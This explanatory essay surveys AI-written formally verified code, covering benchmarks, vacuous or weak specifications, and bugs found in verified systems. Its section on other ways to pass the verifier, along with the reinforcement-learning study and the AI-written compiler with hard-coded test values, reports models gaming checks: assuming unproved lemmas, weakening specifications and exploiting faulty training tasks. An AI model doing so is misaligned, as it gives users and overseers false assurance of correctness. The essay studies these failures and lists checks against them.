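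Better models won't provide the missing specifications. To prove that libexpat reads every XML file correctly, someone would have to translate the XML standard into a formal language, as Anthropic's team did for the much shorter zlib standard. File formats and network protocols at least have standards to translate. A spreadsheet, a photo editor or a company's billing system usually has only a manual, some tests and its users' expectations. It may therefore be possible to prove that such a program never crashes long before anyone can state what it would mean for the whole program to be correct.

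## Having AI write the program and its proof

Most of the large AI-written proofs of 2026 are about programs that people had already written. AI can also write a new program together with its proof, which some researchers call vericoding. The model writes a file, a verifier checks it, and the model uses any error messages to revise the file.

Suppose the requirement is to return the largest number in a list. The first step is to turn it into a specification. For a list a and a result m, it could be:

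{a is not empty} m := max(a) {m is in a, and no element of a is larger than m}

The next step is to write the code:

```
m := a[0]
i := 1
while i < length(a):
    if a[i] > m: m := a[i]
    i := i + 1
return m
```

This code is correct, but an automatic verifier such as Dafny rejects it because the loop has no invariant. The error message points to the postcondition that Dafny couldn't prove. The model then adds hints, which help the verifier without changing what the program does. Three invariants are enough here:

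```
1 ≤ i ≤ length(a)
m is one of the first i elements
none of the first i elements is larger than m
```

For the list [5, 3, 7], the pair (i, m) goes through (1, 5), (2, 5) and (3, 7), and all three statements stay true. When the loop stops, i equals the length of the list, so the postcondition follows and Dafny accepts the file.

The same error message could have meant that the code was wrong, for example if the model had written < instead of > and the program returned the smallest number. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives a model up to 20 attempts. Each time, the model receives its previous attempt, Dafny's messages and a running summary of lessons from earlier attempts. When the task was only to supply missing hints, most of the improvement came within the first five attempts.

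Correct code can also be hard to prove because its author never thought about the proof. *P³* (2026) describes a method in which the model plans the program and the proof together before writing either, as Dijkstra recommended for people. The method solved more tasks than the alternatives on all three benchmarks tried, with each of four models. Testing invariants before trying to prove them also saves effort. In *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*, Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2026) do this by running the program on random inputs. The false invariant "m is larger than a[i − 1]" would fail on the first run, because m and a[0] are equal when the loop starts.

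### Who writes the specification

Wesselink and colleagues keep a person in charge of the specification. Claude reads a published algorithm, rewrites it as pseudocode and drafts the preconditions and postconditions. A person reviews and approves these conditions, and a tool then locks them. The tool also locks every definition they depend on, because redefining "connected", for example, could weaken the specification without changing its text. Claude writes the code, the invariants and the proof, and the person suggests a new strategy if progress stalls.

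The team used this method on 37 difficult algorithms, many of which took a few hours to a few days. One was Hopcroft and Tarjan's test of whether a network stays connected after losing any two of its points.

A model that writes both the code and the specification can put the same misunderstanding into both. If it takes "largest" to mean "furthest from zero", then for [5, −9, 7] the code returns −9, the specification requires −9, and the verifier accepts the program.

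In *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation*, Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model's own specification omits conditions that it should include. They wrote 400 tasks in C, Java, Rust and Python, each with a hidden list of these conditions, and used a solver to check whether the model's specification covered each one. Across four models working without repair, the verifiers accepted 71.0% of the programs, but only 44.1% of the programs were both accepted and had a specification that covered the whole list.

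Repairing the code doesn't fix an incomplete specification. In C, repair raised the number of DeepSeek V3.2's programs that verified from 34 to 60 out of 100, but the number that also covered the requirement rose only from 8 to 11. Better specifications can also make the proof harder. When Qian and colleagues had Kimi K2.7 Code list the constraints in each requirement before formalising them, its average coverage in Rust rose from 70% to 76%, but the number of accepted programs fell from 91 to 60. Counting only accepted programs would make the more careful method look worse.

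### Dafny, Verus and Lean

Dafny is a programming language with verification built in, and its compiler can translate verified programs into Python, Java and other languages. Verus checks programs written in Rust, so they don't need to be translated before they run. Both rely on an SMT solver. Lean is a proof assistant, so the model must write the proof itself, with some help from automation.

*AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the three on 77 textbook algorithms, with equivalent specifications in each. A solution counted if the verifier accepted it and an AI judge agreed that it used the requested algorithm.

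| Model | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, up to 15 rounds of repair | 40.3% | 24.7% | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, up to 8 rounds of repair | 42.9% | 11.7% | 11.7% |

In Dafny, the models could usually write valid code and work on its logic. In Verus, they often couldn't get the syntax right, and they had to handle memory details that Dafny hides. In Lean, they had trouble finding the right proof steps and sometimes cited lemmas that don't exist. The comparison may be unfair to Lean, because keeping the specifications equivalent across the languages meant writing some of them in a form that doesn't suit it.

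Leo de Moura, who created Lean, argues in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that solvers that return only pass or fail give an AI nothing to learn from, whereas Lean displays what remains to be proved after each step. Dafny returns more than pass or fail, since its messages locate the condition that failed and sometimes include a counterexample. De Moura also objects that proofs that rely on a solver can break after a small change or an update. Wesselink and colleagues had similar trouble with Dafny, where a file could fail even though each of its parts verified separately.

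Dafny therefore looks like the easiest choice for a short program, and Verus for code that has to be fast and fit into an existing Rust project. Lean makes more sense when the proof needs mathematics that a solver can't handle, or when users don't want to trust a solver.

### The benchmarks

A model's score on a benchmark depends heavily on how much it has to write. DafnyBench (2024) removes hints for the verifier, namely assertions and loop invariants, from verified programs, and the model only has to put back enough of them for the program to verify. In the Vericoding benchmark (2025), the model is given a specification and must write both the code and the hints.

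Other benchmarks start from plain language. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (Erfan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) used problems from a programming contest site. VeriContest does the same for Rust, and *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) quotes its results. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) used 500 real bug reports and feature requests from large Python projects.

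| Benchmark and date | Tasks | The model writes | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench, 2024 | 782 | Hints | 68% for Claude 3 Opus; about 89% for the best model in a later rerun; 92.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro with AxDafny |
| Vericoding, September 2025 | More than 12,000 | Code and proof | 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean for models available then |
| AlgoVeri, February 2026 | 77 in each language | Code and proof | 40.3% in Dafny, 24.7% in Verus and 7.8% in Lean for Gemini 3 Flash |
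| NL2VC-60, April 2026 | 60, of which 11 used | Specification, code and proof | 10 of 11 verified for Gemma 4-31B |
| VeriContest, May 2026 | 946 | Specification, code and proof | 5.51% for GPT-5.5 and 1.88% for Claude Opus 4.7, on the problems from LeetCode |
| LCB-Pro-Dafny, June 2026 | 250 | Code and proof | 56.4% with AxDafny; 11.6% for one attempt by GPT-5.5 |
| SWE-Proof, September 2026 | 500 | Python patch, specification, code and proof | 85% of issues resolved by Claude Opus 4.8; 95% when given a correct specification |
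| VeriCodeBench, September 2026 | 400 | Specification, code and proof | 60.3% for Claude Sonnet 5; 65.5% with better prompts and repair |

In the table, AxDafny scores 92.7% on DafnyBench, where it was given a working program and only had to add hints for the verifier, and 56.4% on LCB-Pro-Dafny, where it also had to write a program to solve a contest problem. The problems also differ in difficulty, so the extra writing doesn't explain the whole gap. Among the contest problems, AxDafny solved 75% of the easy ones and 28% of the hard ones.

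Repair also makes a large difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 68.5% of DafnyBench in a single attempt, about the same as the 2024 result, which allowed some repair. Most of the improvement to 92.7% came from more attempts with feedback.

These scores are weak evidence of what a large project can achieve. The agents that proved security properties of Signal's code had four weeks and expert guidance, while a benchmark usually allows a few attempts and no help. Newer models also do better, so most of the scores are lower than what AI could achieve by the end of 2026.

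SWE-Proof offers a cleaner comparison because it varies what one model is given on the same 500 tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 85.0% of the issues without help. Asking it to write a specification and verify its work didn't help (84.8% on average), but giving it a correct specification raised the rate to 95.1%. About three points of that gain came from learning which functions to change, and the other seven from the specification itself.

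One of the issues concerned a plotting library that cut off part of a graph. The correct specification requires the graph's frame to enclose every point and each of its four sides to touch at least one point. Without the second condition, a frame much larger than necessary would also meet the specification.

Ma and colleagues also had AI auditors examine the specifications that Claude wrote for itself, and only 56% passed. The specifications that failed usually covered too few functions, and the auditors rarely objected to what they required of a function. For example, if an issue affected both the graph on the screen and the saved image, the specification might mention only the screen. The verdicts are evidence of these faults, but the auditors were language models and could be wrong.

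### Programs made of several functions

Proving functions one at a time doesn't guarantee that a program made of them can be proved. When a verifier checks a call, it normally uses only the called function's specification, not its code. Suppose a model correctly writes `abs(x)`, which removes a minus sign, and proves the postcondition "the result is at least 0". If `distance(a, b)` returns `abs(a − b)`, the verifier can't prove that the distance between 3 and 7 is 4, because the postcondition would also allow `abs(−4)` to return 100.

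DafnyComp, a 2025 benchmark by Xu and colleagues, has models write the specifications and proof hints for 300 programs that each contain several functions. Models that did well on single functions did far worse on these programs, often because one function's specification was too weak or didn't match what another needed.

Data structures cause a similar problem. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a red-black tree, which keeps data sorted by rearranging a few branches after each insertion. A model can often prove that one rearrangement keeps the order, but proving the full insertion correct is much harder because the whole tree must also stay balanced.

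Programs that do the same job can also differ in how easy they are to verify. In *Diversifying to Verify*, Yu and Martins (2026) had a model solve each of 73 tasks in four ways, using either arrays or linked lists, and either loops or recursion. The verifier Why3 accepted 96 of the 292 programs at first and 154 (52.7%) after two rounds of repair.

A program that uses arrays needs proofs that every index is in range, and one that uses lists needs lemmas about their structure. A recursive function often matches a recursive specification, but a loop needs an invariant that summarises the work done so far. In one task, both array versions passed verification on the first attempt, while both list versions needed two repairs.

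At least one of the four versions passed for 49 of the 73 tasks, compared with 44 for the most successful kind alone. Writing all four therefore solved only five more tasks for roughly four times the work, but trying another design is still worthwhile when a proof gets stuck. The array and list versions had separate specifications, which Yu and Martins did not prove equivalent, so some of the differences in results could come from the specifications.

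### Verified programs with no postcondition

In November 2026, Vempaty and colleagues examined what a verifier had proved about AI-written programs. They rebuilt a method that Li and colleagues had published in 2025, in which a model writes a program in Dafny, Dafny verifies it, and a compiler translates it into Python. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to generate ten programs for each of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises.

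| Programs for HumanEval | Share |
|---|---|
| Accepted by Dafny | 99.1% of all 1,640 |
| No postcondition | 94.7% of those accepted |
| A postcondition that didn't refer to the separate specification | 3.4% of those accepted |
| A postcondition that referred to the specification | 1.9% of those accepted |

Without a postcondition, Dafny can still prove that a program stops and never reads outside a list, but not that its answer is right, because nobody has stated what the right answer is. The programs contained example inputs with expected outputs, but Dafny assumes these checks pass during verification and runs them only later, as ordinary tests.

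Two harder sets of problems gave similar results. Dafny accepted 97.2% of the programs in one set and 92.2% in the other, but only 2.7% and 2.3% of the accepted programs, respectively, had a postcondition that referred to the specification.

Vempaty and colleagues don't blame Li's method for this. The example in its prompt has no postcondition, and Claude probably copied that pattern, though the experiment can't separate the effect of the prompt from that of the model. Most of the programs weren't wrong, since 92.6% of all the HumanEval programs passed the basic tests. The label "verified" was the problem because it could suggest that Dafny had proved the answers correct.

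The researchers' check also has limits, because it only looks for a postcondition that names a function or condition defined in the separate specification file. It rejects a useful postcondition written directly in the code, such as "the result is 2x", and accepts one that names a condition that is always true.

The paper's example of a weak condition also concerns the largest number in a list. A specification defines `MaxCorrect` as "the result is at least 0", and the program's postcondition requires `MaxCorrect` to hold. A program that returns 0 for [5, 3, 7] satisfies this postcondition, so Dafny accepts it. The check also accepts it, because the postcondition refers to the specification by name.

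The team then used its own system, VCG, to write Rust programs in which every component had a proof. VCG rejects any component that fails the check. On one benchmark, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.48%) failed hidden tests, and on another, 229 of 1,545 (14.82%) did. Weak specifications are a likely cause, but mistakes in the translation to Rust, the code around the program or the tests themselves could also explain some of the failures.

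VeriContest's stricter method turns the postcondition into a small program and runs it on right and wrong outputs. Given [5, 3, 7], it should accept 7 and reject 0. Of 1,316 VCG programs that passed both Dafny and the hidden tests, only 535 also passed VeriContest's full set of checks, which covers preconditions too. So a program can give the right answers in tests while its proof establishes much less than full correctness. The 535 programs were 7.79% of all attempts, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.5. This doesn't show that VCG is the better system, because it had several agents and rounds of repair.

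### Other ways to pass the verifier

A model can also assume what it was supposed to prove. Dafny and Verus have an `assume` statement, and Lean has `sorry`, which stands in for a missing proof. These are useful while a proof is unfinished, but a checker that doesn't reject them may let them into the final version. Some models also change the specification, or write a program that meets it but that nobody would want.

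| What the model does | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes a lemma or adds an axiom | `assume` in Dafny, or `sorry` in Lean | Reject these constructs and list every axiom the final theorem uses |
| Weakens the specification | Redefines "sorted" as "true" | Lock the specification and all its definitions |
| Rules out every input | Adds the precondition "false" | Ask for an input that meets the preconditions |
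| Writes a postcondition that is too weak | "The result is at least 0" | Try it on outputs known to be wrong |
| Chooses an easier algorithm | Tries every possibility instead of using a fast method | Specify the cost, or test the speed |
| Proves a copy of the code | Proves a Lean version of a Python function | Run both versions on many inputs |

These tricks affect benchmark results. In AlgoVeri, Dafny accepted 43 of Gemini 3 Flash's 77 programs, but the AI judge rejected 12 of those 43. Lean accepted 18 solutions by GPT-5.3 Codex, and the judge rejected 9 of them. Some of the rejected solutions relied on unproved assumptions, and others used a simpler algorithm than the one requested.

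An algorithm that is easier to prove correct may be too slow or use too much memory to be useful. Breen and colleagues translated 127 verified programs for easy and medium contest problems into Python and ran the contests' own tests. Only 38 passed. The other 89 ran out of time or memory, and none gave a wrong answer. The specifications set no limit on running time, so the model could satisfy them with a slow method that was easy to prove correct. Dafny's translation to Python also slowed some programs down.

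Training can encourage a model to exploit weak specifications. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, rewarded a model whenever Dafny accepted its program. The success rate rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the model had learned to do this on the training tasks. After Tan removed the faulty tasks and let the model see Dafny's messages, the rate on the remaining tasks rose from 9.7% to 31.1%, a lower but more meaningful result.

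When the model also writes the specification, a trivial one such as "ensures true" always verifies, while a more serious one may fail and receive less reward in training. *SpecRL* (2026) therefore describes a training method that gives no reward for trivial specifications, `assume` statements or changes to the original code. A weak specification such as "the result is at least 0" would still pass such a filter.

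Python programs can't be proved directly in Lean, so proofs about a copy of the code are harder to avoid. For SWE-Proof, Ma and colleagues compared each reference solution with the real Python function on at least 100,000 inputs. Lean programs first had to go through another AI-written translation, which the researchers call the weakest link in their guarantee.

They also needed axioms about existing functions, since proving every function that a patch calls would take too long. One axiom was that a function returns all the points of a graph in their original order. To check the axioms, they ran the real functions on random and deliberately awkward inputs, and rejected an axiom after a single violation. An axiom that passes may still be false for an untested input.

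### Whether anyone still has to read it

Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that AI would make formal verification mainstream. He would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it, and he expects developers to stop reading AI-written code, just as they don't read compiler output. He accepts that someone would still have to get the specification right, but considers this much easier than writing a proof by hand. He says AI could help by translating between formal and ordinary language, and he calls the risk of losing details manageable.

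De Moura also wants proof to replace much of today's code review. He cites a 100,000-line C compiler that AI agents wrote in two weeks, which contains values hard-coded to pass its tests. He argues that any fixed set of tests invites this, whereas "a proof cannot be gamed". He also thinks the company that supplies the AI should not control the verifier. Lean suits this arrangement because users need to trust only its small proof checker, and they can export a proof and run it through other checkers. He told Lorica (2026), in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, that two of those checkers have themselves been verified.

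His claim is right about a fixed theorem, but a theorem can leave out what users want. In his main example, Claude rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, for files under one gigabyte. A compressor and decompressor that both left every file unchanged would also satisfy that theorem. The evidence that Claude's version makes files smaller comes from its code and from the library's tests, which it passed.

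In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 programme thesis of the British research agency ARIA, Ammann expects large groups of AI agents to produce verified software, hardware designs and control systems. As the agents do more of the proving, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will have to understand and check. The programme therefore funds tools that help people check specifications by looking for hidden assumptions and unusual cases, along with research on who should decide which risks are acceptable. It also moved £18 million from training AI models to its tools, because AI had advanced faster than expected.

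None of the three argues that a proof makes it safe to ignore the specification. Their disagreement with people like Tolmach and Klaus is more about how hard the remaining work is. The evidence from SWE-Proof and VeriCodeBench suggests that Kleppmann underestimated the risk of letting AI write the specification. Claude Opus 4.8 almost always produced a correct patch when it had a good specification, but it often failed to write a good specification itself.

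De Moura suggests using a slow but obviously correct reference program as the specification. This works for a sorting function or a file format, but nobody can write an obviously correct program for "treat borrowers fairly". For such requirements, the locked specification that Wesselink and colleagues use is a better approach, with a person approving it before the AI starts on the proof.

Human and AI reviewers both failed to notice that Moonwell's price calculation left out a multiplication. As well as reading the specification, whoever approves it should therefore see examples of outputs it accepts and rejects.

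## Judging a claim that software is formally verified

People have found bugs in many programs with machine-checked proofs. The bugs were either in the proof's trusted base, such as the specification or the model of the machine, or in unverified code around the proved part. Knowing about these bugs helps people decide what to ask before relying on such a program.

### Compilers and distributed systems

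In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues describe how they spent three years generating random C programs, compiling each with several compilers and comparing the results. They reported 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested produced wrong code for some valid programs.

One of the 11 was CompCert. Six of its bugs were in the front end, which reads the C code and had not been proved correct. One of these made a compiled program treat −1 as greater than 1. Two more came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. CompCert could therefore produce an invalid instruction, though the next tool rejected it. After about six years of processor time, the researchers had found no bugs in CompCert's optimizing stage, compared with 49 in GCC's and 75 in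 LLVM's.

Later random tests made newer versions of CompCert stop with an internal error on some programs, according to a comment on the blog post *Trust, But Verify*. These errors don't contradict CompCert's theorem, which covers only compilations that succeed.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep data consistent across several machines. It found 16 bugs, 11 of them in the thin layer of code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. Verdi, for example, deleted its old copy of the data before the new copy was safely on disk, so a crash in between lost data.

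Three bugs were in the verification tools. IronFleet's build tool stopped reading the verifier's output too early and missed the message that the solver had crashed. It then reported success, even for a program that asserted "false".

The other two were in specifications. IronFleet's specification did not require that a request arriving twice take effect only once. The code handled this correctly, but the program still verified after the researchers changed seven lines to disable the feature. IronFleet's developers replied that their definition of correctness didn't include this guarantee, and they added a comment saying so. A bank that built on the altered server without reading the comment could have paid the same bill twice.

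Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the study and found no mistakes in the protocols, even though they looked specifically for them and such protocols are notoriously hard to get right.

### An overflow beneath a verified program

kirancodes has since run a similar test on lean-zip, the Lean version of zlib that de Moura cites as a success. kirancodes removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't know the code was verified, then asked Claude to attack it. Sixteen fuzzers tried 105 million inputs over about 19 hours. They found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but they exposed two bugs in code the proofs didn't cover.

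The more serious bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that manages memory for every Lean program. To create an array of n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes. A ZIP file can give a false size of 2^64 − 1 bytes for its contents, and adding 24 to that wraps round to 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes and copies in the file's contents, which run past the end of the reserved space. A 156-byte file can trigger this. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026, and a fix was pending when kirancodes described it.

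The other bug was in lean-zip's archive reader, which no theorem covered. The reader used the size given in the file without checking it, ran out of memory and crashed. The theorem that decompression reverses compression is still true, because it covers neither the runtime nor the archive reader.

### The dispute over Cryspen

Cryspen, a company that makes cryptographic software, advertised its library libcrux as formally verified. The product page promised "the highest level of assurance" that libcrux was "safe to use and free of bugs". But in the library's documentation, *libcrux 0.0.4*, Cryspen describes it as a pre-release and asks people to contact the maintainers before using it in production.

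Nadim Kobeissi, of the security company Symbolic Software, began publicly reporting bugs in Cryspen's libraries in February 2026. The latest version of his paper, *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), describes 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. He calls the libraries' owner CE Labs, after a company that Cryspen spun off in June. Nine of the vulnerabilities were in unverified code. One of these caused decryption failures in Signal, and another let a counter wrap round to zero, so that hpke-rs reused a number that must never repeat. VulnCheck, which tracks security flaws, rates the flaws corrected by one group of libcrux fixes at 8.7 out of 10 for severity.

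Bhargavan (2026), Cryspen's chief research scientist, answered for the company in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. He agreed that verified libraries can have bugs but said they usually appear in unverified parts. His main example was HACL*, an older library with 245,000 lines of verified source code. In nine years, its developers twice found mistakes in the specifications, while users more often found mistakes in 1,800 lines of unverified C. Bhargavan admitted that he had introduced one of the libcrux bugs, in a fallback for certain processors. But he wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" and that Cryspen verifies all the code again before accepting any change.

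Symbolic Software responded with three mistakes in the specifications and proofs for ML-KEM, a standard for agreeing on secret keys that is meant to withstand quantum computers. One is easy to check. To decompress a number y stored in d bits, the standard multiplies it by 3,329, divides by 2^d and rounds to the nearest whole number. A program can do this by adding half the divisor before dividing and then rounding down:

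```
standard, d = 1:        (3,329 × y + 1) / 2
specification, d = 1:   (3,329 × y + 1,664) / 2
```

For y = 0, the standard gives 0, but the specification gives 832. The number 1,664 is half of 3,329, rounded down, so it is right for compression, which divides by 3,329. Someone apparently copied it from the compression formula.

The code that users run adds the right number, so Bhargavan was correct here that the code had no bug. But no valid proof could have shown that the code matched this specification, because the two give different answers. Cryspen's build files set the checker to accept the relevant module without checking its proofs, while the documentation listed the module as fully verified. The same happened with a lemma stating that 12-bit numbers, which go up to 4,095, fit into a single bit. Symbolic Software found no automated run that checked the lemma's proof.

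This conflicts with Bhargavan's statement that every change triggers a new verification. Both accounts could be true if each run included every module but accepted some without checking them. Even then, Cryspen should not have called those modules verified. Kobeissi found the same kinds of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, but also found that the two projects differed greatly in how clearly they described their limits and in whether they routinely ran their proofs.

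Another mistake was in the model of the machine. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen's libcrux* (2026) reports that the model described multiplication incorrectly for certain Intel instructions, which undermined the proofs that relied on that description.

| Where the bug was | CompCert, 2011 | Three distributed systems, 2017 | lean-zip, 2026 | libcrux and hpke-rs, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
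| Specification | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Unverified code around the proved part | 6 | 11 | 1 | 9 |
| Model of the machine | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Checker, build tools or runtime | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Of these 39 bugs, 27 were in unverified code. The testers used different methods, so the exact share means little. None of the bugs counts as a fault in proved code, but that is partly a matter of definition, since any mistake that a valid proof allows counts as a fault in the specification. Still, weak specifications would have left many wrong results for the testers to find, and they found few despite long searches.

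### What an outsider can check

Keles argued in November 2026 that a person can check a bug report but often can't check a claim of verification. A bug report includes an input that anyone can run the program on. A proof covers all inputs, so a single mistake in the definitions, the model of the machine or the checker may invalidate it, and the reader would have to examine all three. In the Cryspen dispute, for example, anyone could calculate that 1,664 / 2 is 832, but someone had to read the build files to discover that the proof had never run.

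Keles adds that people used to trust verified systems such as seL4 partly because of who built them. A proof took years, other experts reviewed it, and publishing a trivial theorem would have damaged a researcher's reputation. He roughly guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by a thousand, far more than those experts can review. He therefore wants people to drop that phrase, say instead that someone verified property X of program Y, and list what that person had to trust.

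That is good advice, although a bug report is easier to check partly because it shows only that a program fails on one input.

Some tools reduce what an outsider has to examine. With Lean's comparator, a person writes the theorem in one file and an AI supplies the proof in another. According to Reservoir, Lean's package index, comparator guarantees that the proof establishes exactly that theorem, uses only permitted axioms and passes Lean's checker. It can also run the proof through nanoda, a separately written checker, so a false proof would have to exploit a mistake in both checkers to be accepted. A person then has to read only the theorem and its definitions.

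The code that runs may also differ from the code the theorem is about. Lean lets programmers replace a function with a faster one when the program is compiled, without proving that the two agree. SafeVerify, another tool for checking Lean proofs, doesn't look for such replacements. According to its page on Reservoir, users should search for them separately.

A proof about the compiled program closes that gap. Keles thinks such proofs solve only a small part of the problem, since users must still trust the models of the processor and of Linux. This seems too pessimistic, because a compiler error cost the Curve pools about $37 million. But he is right that the property being proved matters more. Neither a second checker nor a proof about the compiled program would have revealed the missing rule in IronFleet.

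Even a precise claim can be easy to misread. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example of a library that reads data in pieces. Its fuzz test opens the data, reads once and closes it. This test can be proved never to crash, but the library has a bug that appears on the second read. If the data has 64 bytes and a program asks for 40 bytes twice, the second read runs from byte 40 to byte 80, which is 16 bytes past the end. A reader who takes the proof to mean that the library never crashes would be wrong.

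The OSS-Fuzz proofs have this limitation, as Anthropic and Theorem acknowledge. Lim and colleagues propose replacing each fuzz test with a program that can make any permitted sequence of calls, so that a proof would cover every client that follows the library's rules. They have written such programs for 29 libraries but have not proved them. These proofs will be harder because the sequences can be any length.

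### Questions to ask

The questions below extend Baek's questions about bytecode to software in general. The answers are for an imaginary contract that stores people's ether.

| Question | A good answer | A bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which exact code? | "The bytecode at this address, which has this hash" | "Our protocol" |
| Which property? | "Recorded balances never exceed the ether held" | "It has no bugs" |
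| Under which assumptions? | "No two balances share a storage slot, and the EVM model is right" | "None, it's mathematics" |
| What checked the proof? | "Two separate checkers, and this command runs both" | "Our AI confirmed it" |
| Does the proof fail when someone inserts a bug? | "Yes, for 48 of 50 changes, and the other two were harmless" | "It passed, so we didn't try" |
| What lies outside the proof? | "The website, the owner's key and the price oracle" | "Nothing important" |
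| Who has read the specification? | "Two people who didn't write it, and they tried it on known cases" | "The AI that wrote the code" |
| What happens after the next change? | "All proofs run again, and we don't release if any fails or is skipped" | "We verified version 1" |

The order matters because nobody can judge the assumptions or the specification before knowing which code and which property the developers mean. If the developers can't name the property, or if no outsider can run the proof, it is safest to treat the program as unverified. Other bad answers only limit the proof's usefulness. For example, a proof of version 1 still helps someone who uses version 1.

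Even careful developers may leave part of the first question to the user. CopilotVerifier checks C programs that monitor other systems as those systems run, and it relies on the compiler Clang to interpret the C code. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) warns that another compiler, or even another version of Clang, could change what the program does, so users have to make sure that their own compiler doesn't.

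Verified Garbage (2026) is clear about which properties it claims for the AI-written assembly code in an experimental cryptographic library. It says the code computes the specified function, never does anything the processor's rules leave undefined, and takes the same time whatever the secret data is, so an attacker can't learn secrets by timing it. The library supports six kinds of processor, so users also have to trust the formal models of all six.

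*Granite* (2026), which describes a method for proving that a processor doesn't leak secrets, lists its assumptions in a way that others could copy. They include a description of the processor's instructions in about 700 lines, models of the memory and the outside world, Rocq's checker, and the program that prints the finished circuit. The processor's design isn't on the list because it has a proof. Other projects may make different assumptions. *SoK* (2026), a survey of tools for checking cryptographic proof systems, notes that the proofs for one such system, OpenVM, assume without proof that the mechanism connecting its components is sound.

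Developers can answer the question about inserted bugs automatically. Fonseca and colleagues wrote a tool that disables random pieces of IronFleet's code and runs the verifier again. For three functions, the tool needed on average 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts to find a change that removed the protection against repeated requests and still passed verification. An outsider can answer the last question in the table by breaking a proof on purpose and seeing whether the project's automated checks fail. This would have exposed the skipped proofs in libcrux.

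Knowing what a proof leaves out also shows where to test. Fonseca and colleagues built tests aimed only at the specifications, the tools and the code that connects the proved part to everything else. These tests detected 13 of the 16 bugs in their study.

### When other work is worth more

Fuzzing is often the better first step for code that changes every week. It also suits the unverified parts of a program, such as the file-reading code where lean-zip crashed. An audit is the better choice when nobody can say precisely what the program should do or when the rules themselves are in doubt, because judging whether a formula makes economic sense takes a reviewer rather than a proof checker.

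Monitoring suits assumptions that may stop being true after the proof is finished. A service can compare a reported price with prices on several exchanges every few seconds, or check after each block that a contract still holds enough ether. The team can often reuse an invariant from its specification and trigger an alarm when it is violated. But a thief may take everything in one transaction, before anyone can respond.

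A withdrawal limit can reduce losses even from an attack nobody foresaw. Suppose a contract holds $50 million and lets at most $500,000 leave per hour. If the team notices a theft and stops withdrawals within two hours, the thief gets about $1 million at most, whether the cause was a bug, a false price or a stolen key. This is true only if the limit works and the thief can't raise it. Those two properties concern a few lines of code, so they are well worth proving, even in a project that can't afford to verify anything else.

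Auditors have begun to use formal tools without promising a proof of the whole system. Least Authority's *The Growing Use of Formal Verification in Software Security Audits* (2026) explains that clients often have unfinished code and no complete specification, and that an audit lasts only a few weeks. The company's auditors model part of the program and use tools such as Lean and the SMT solver cvc5 to look for violations. A person then traces each violation back to the original code to see whether it is a real bug or a fault in the model.

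While building the model, the auditors also learn which parts of the software it can't represent, such as network code or operations that bypass the language's safety checks, and they review those by hand. Least Authority sells these audits, so it has a reason to value human review. But most of the bugs in CompCert, the three distributed systems and libcrux were in code that no proof covered, which supports the company's advice to concentrate on what the model leaves out.
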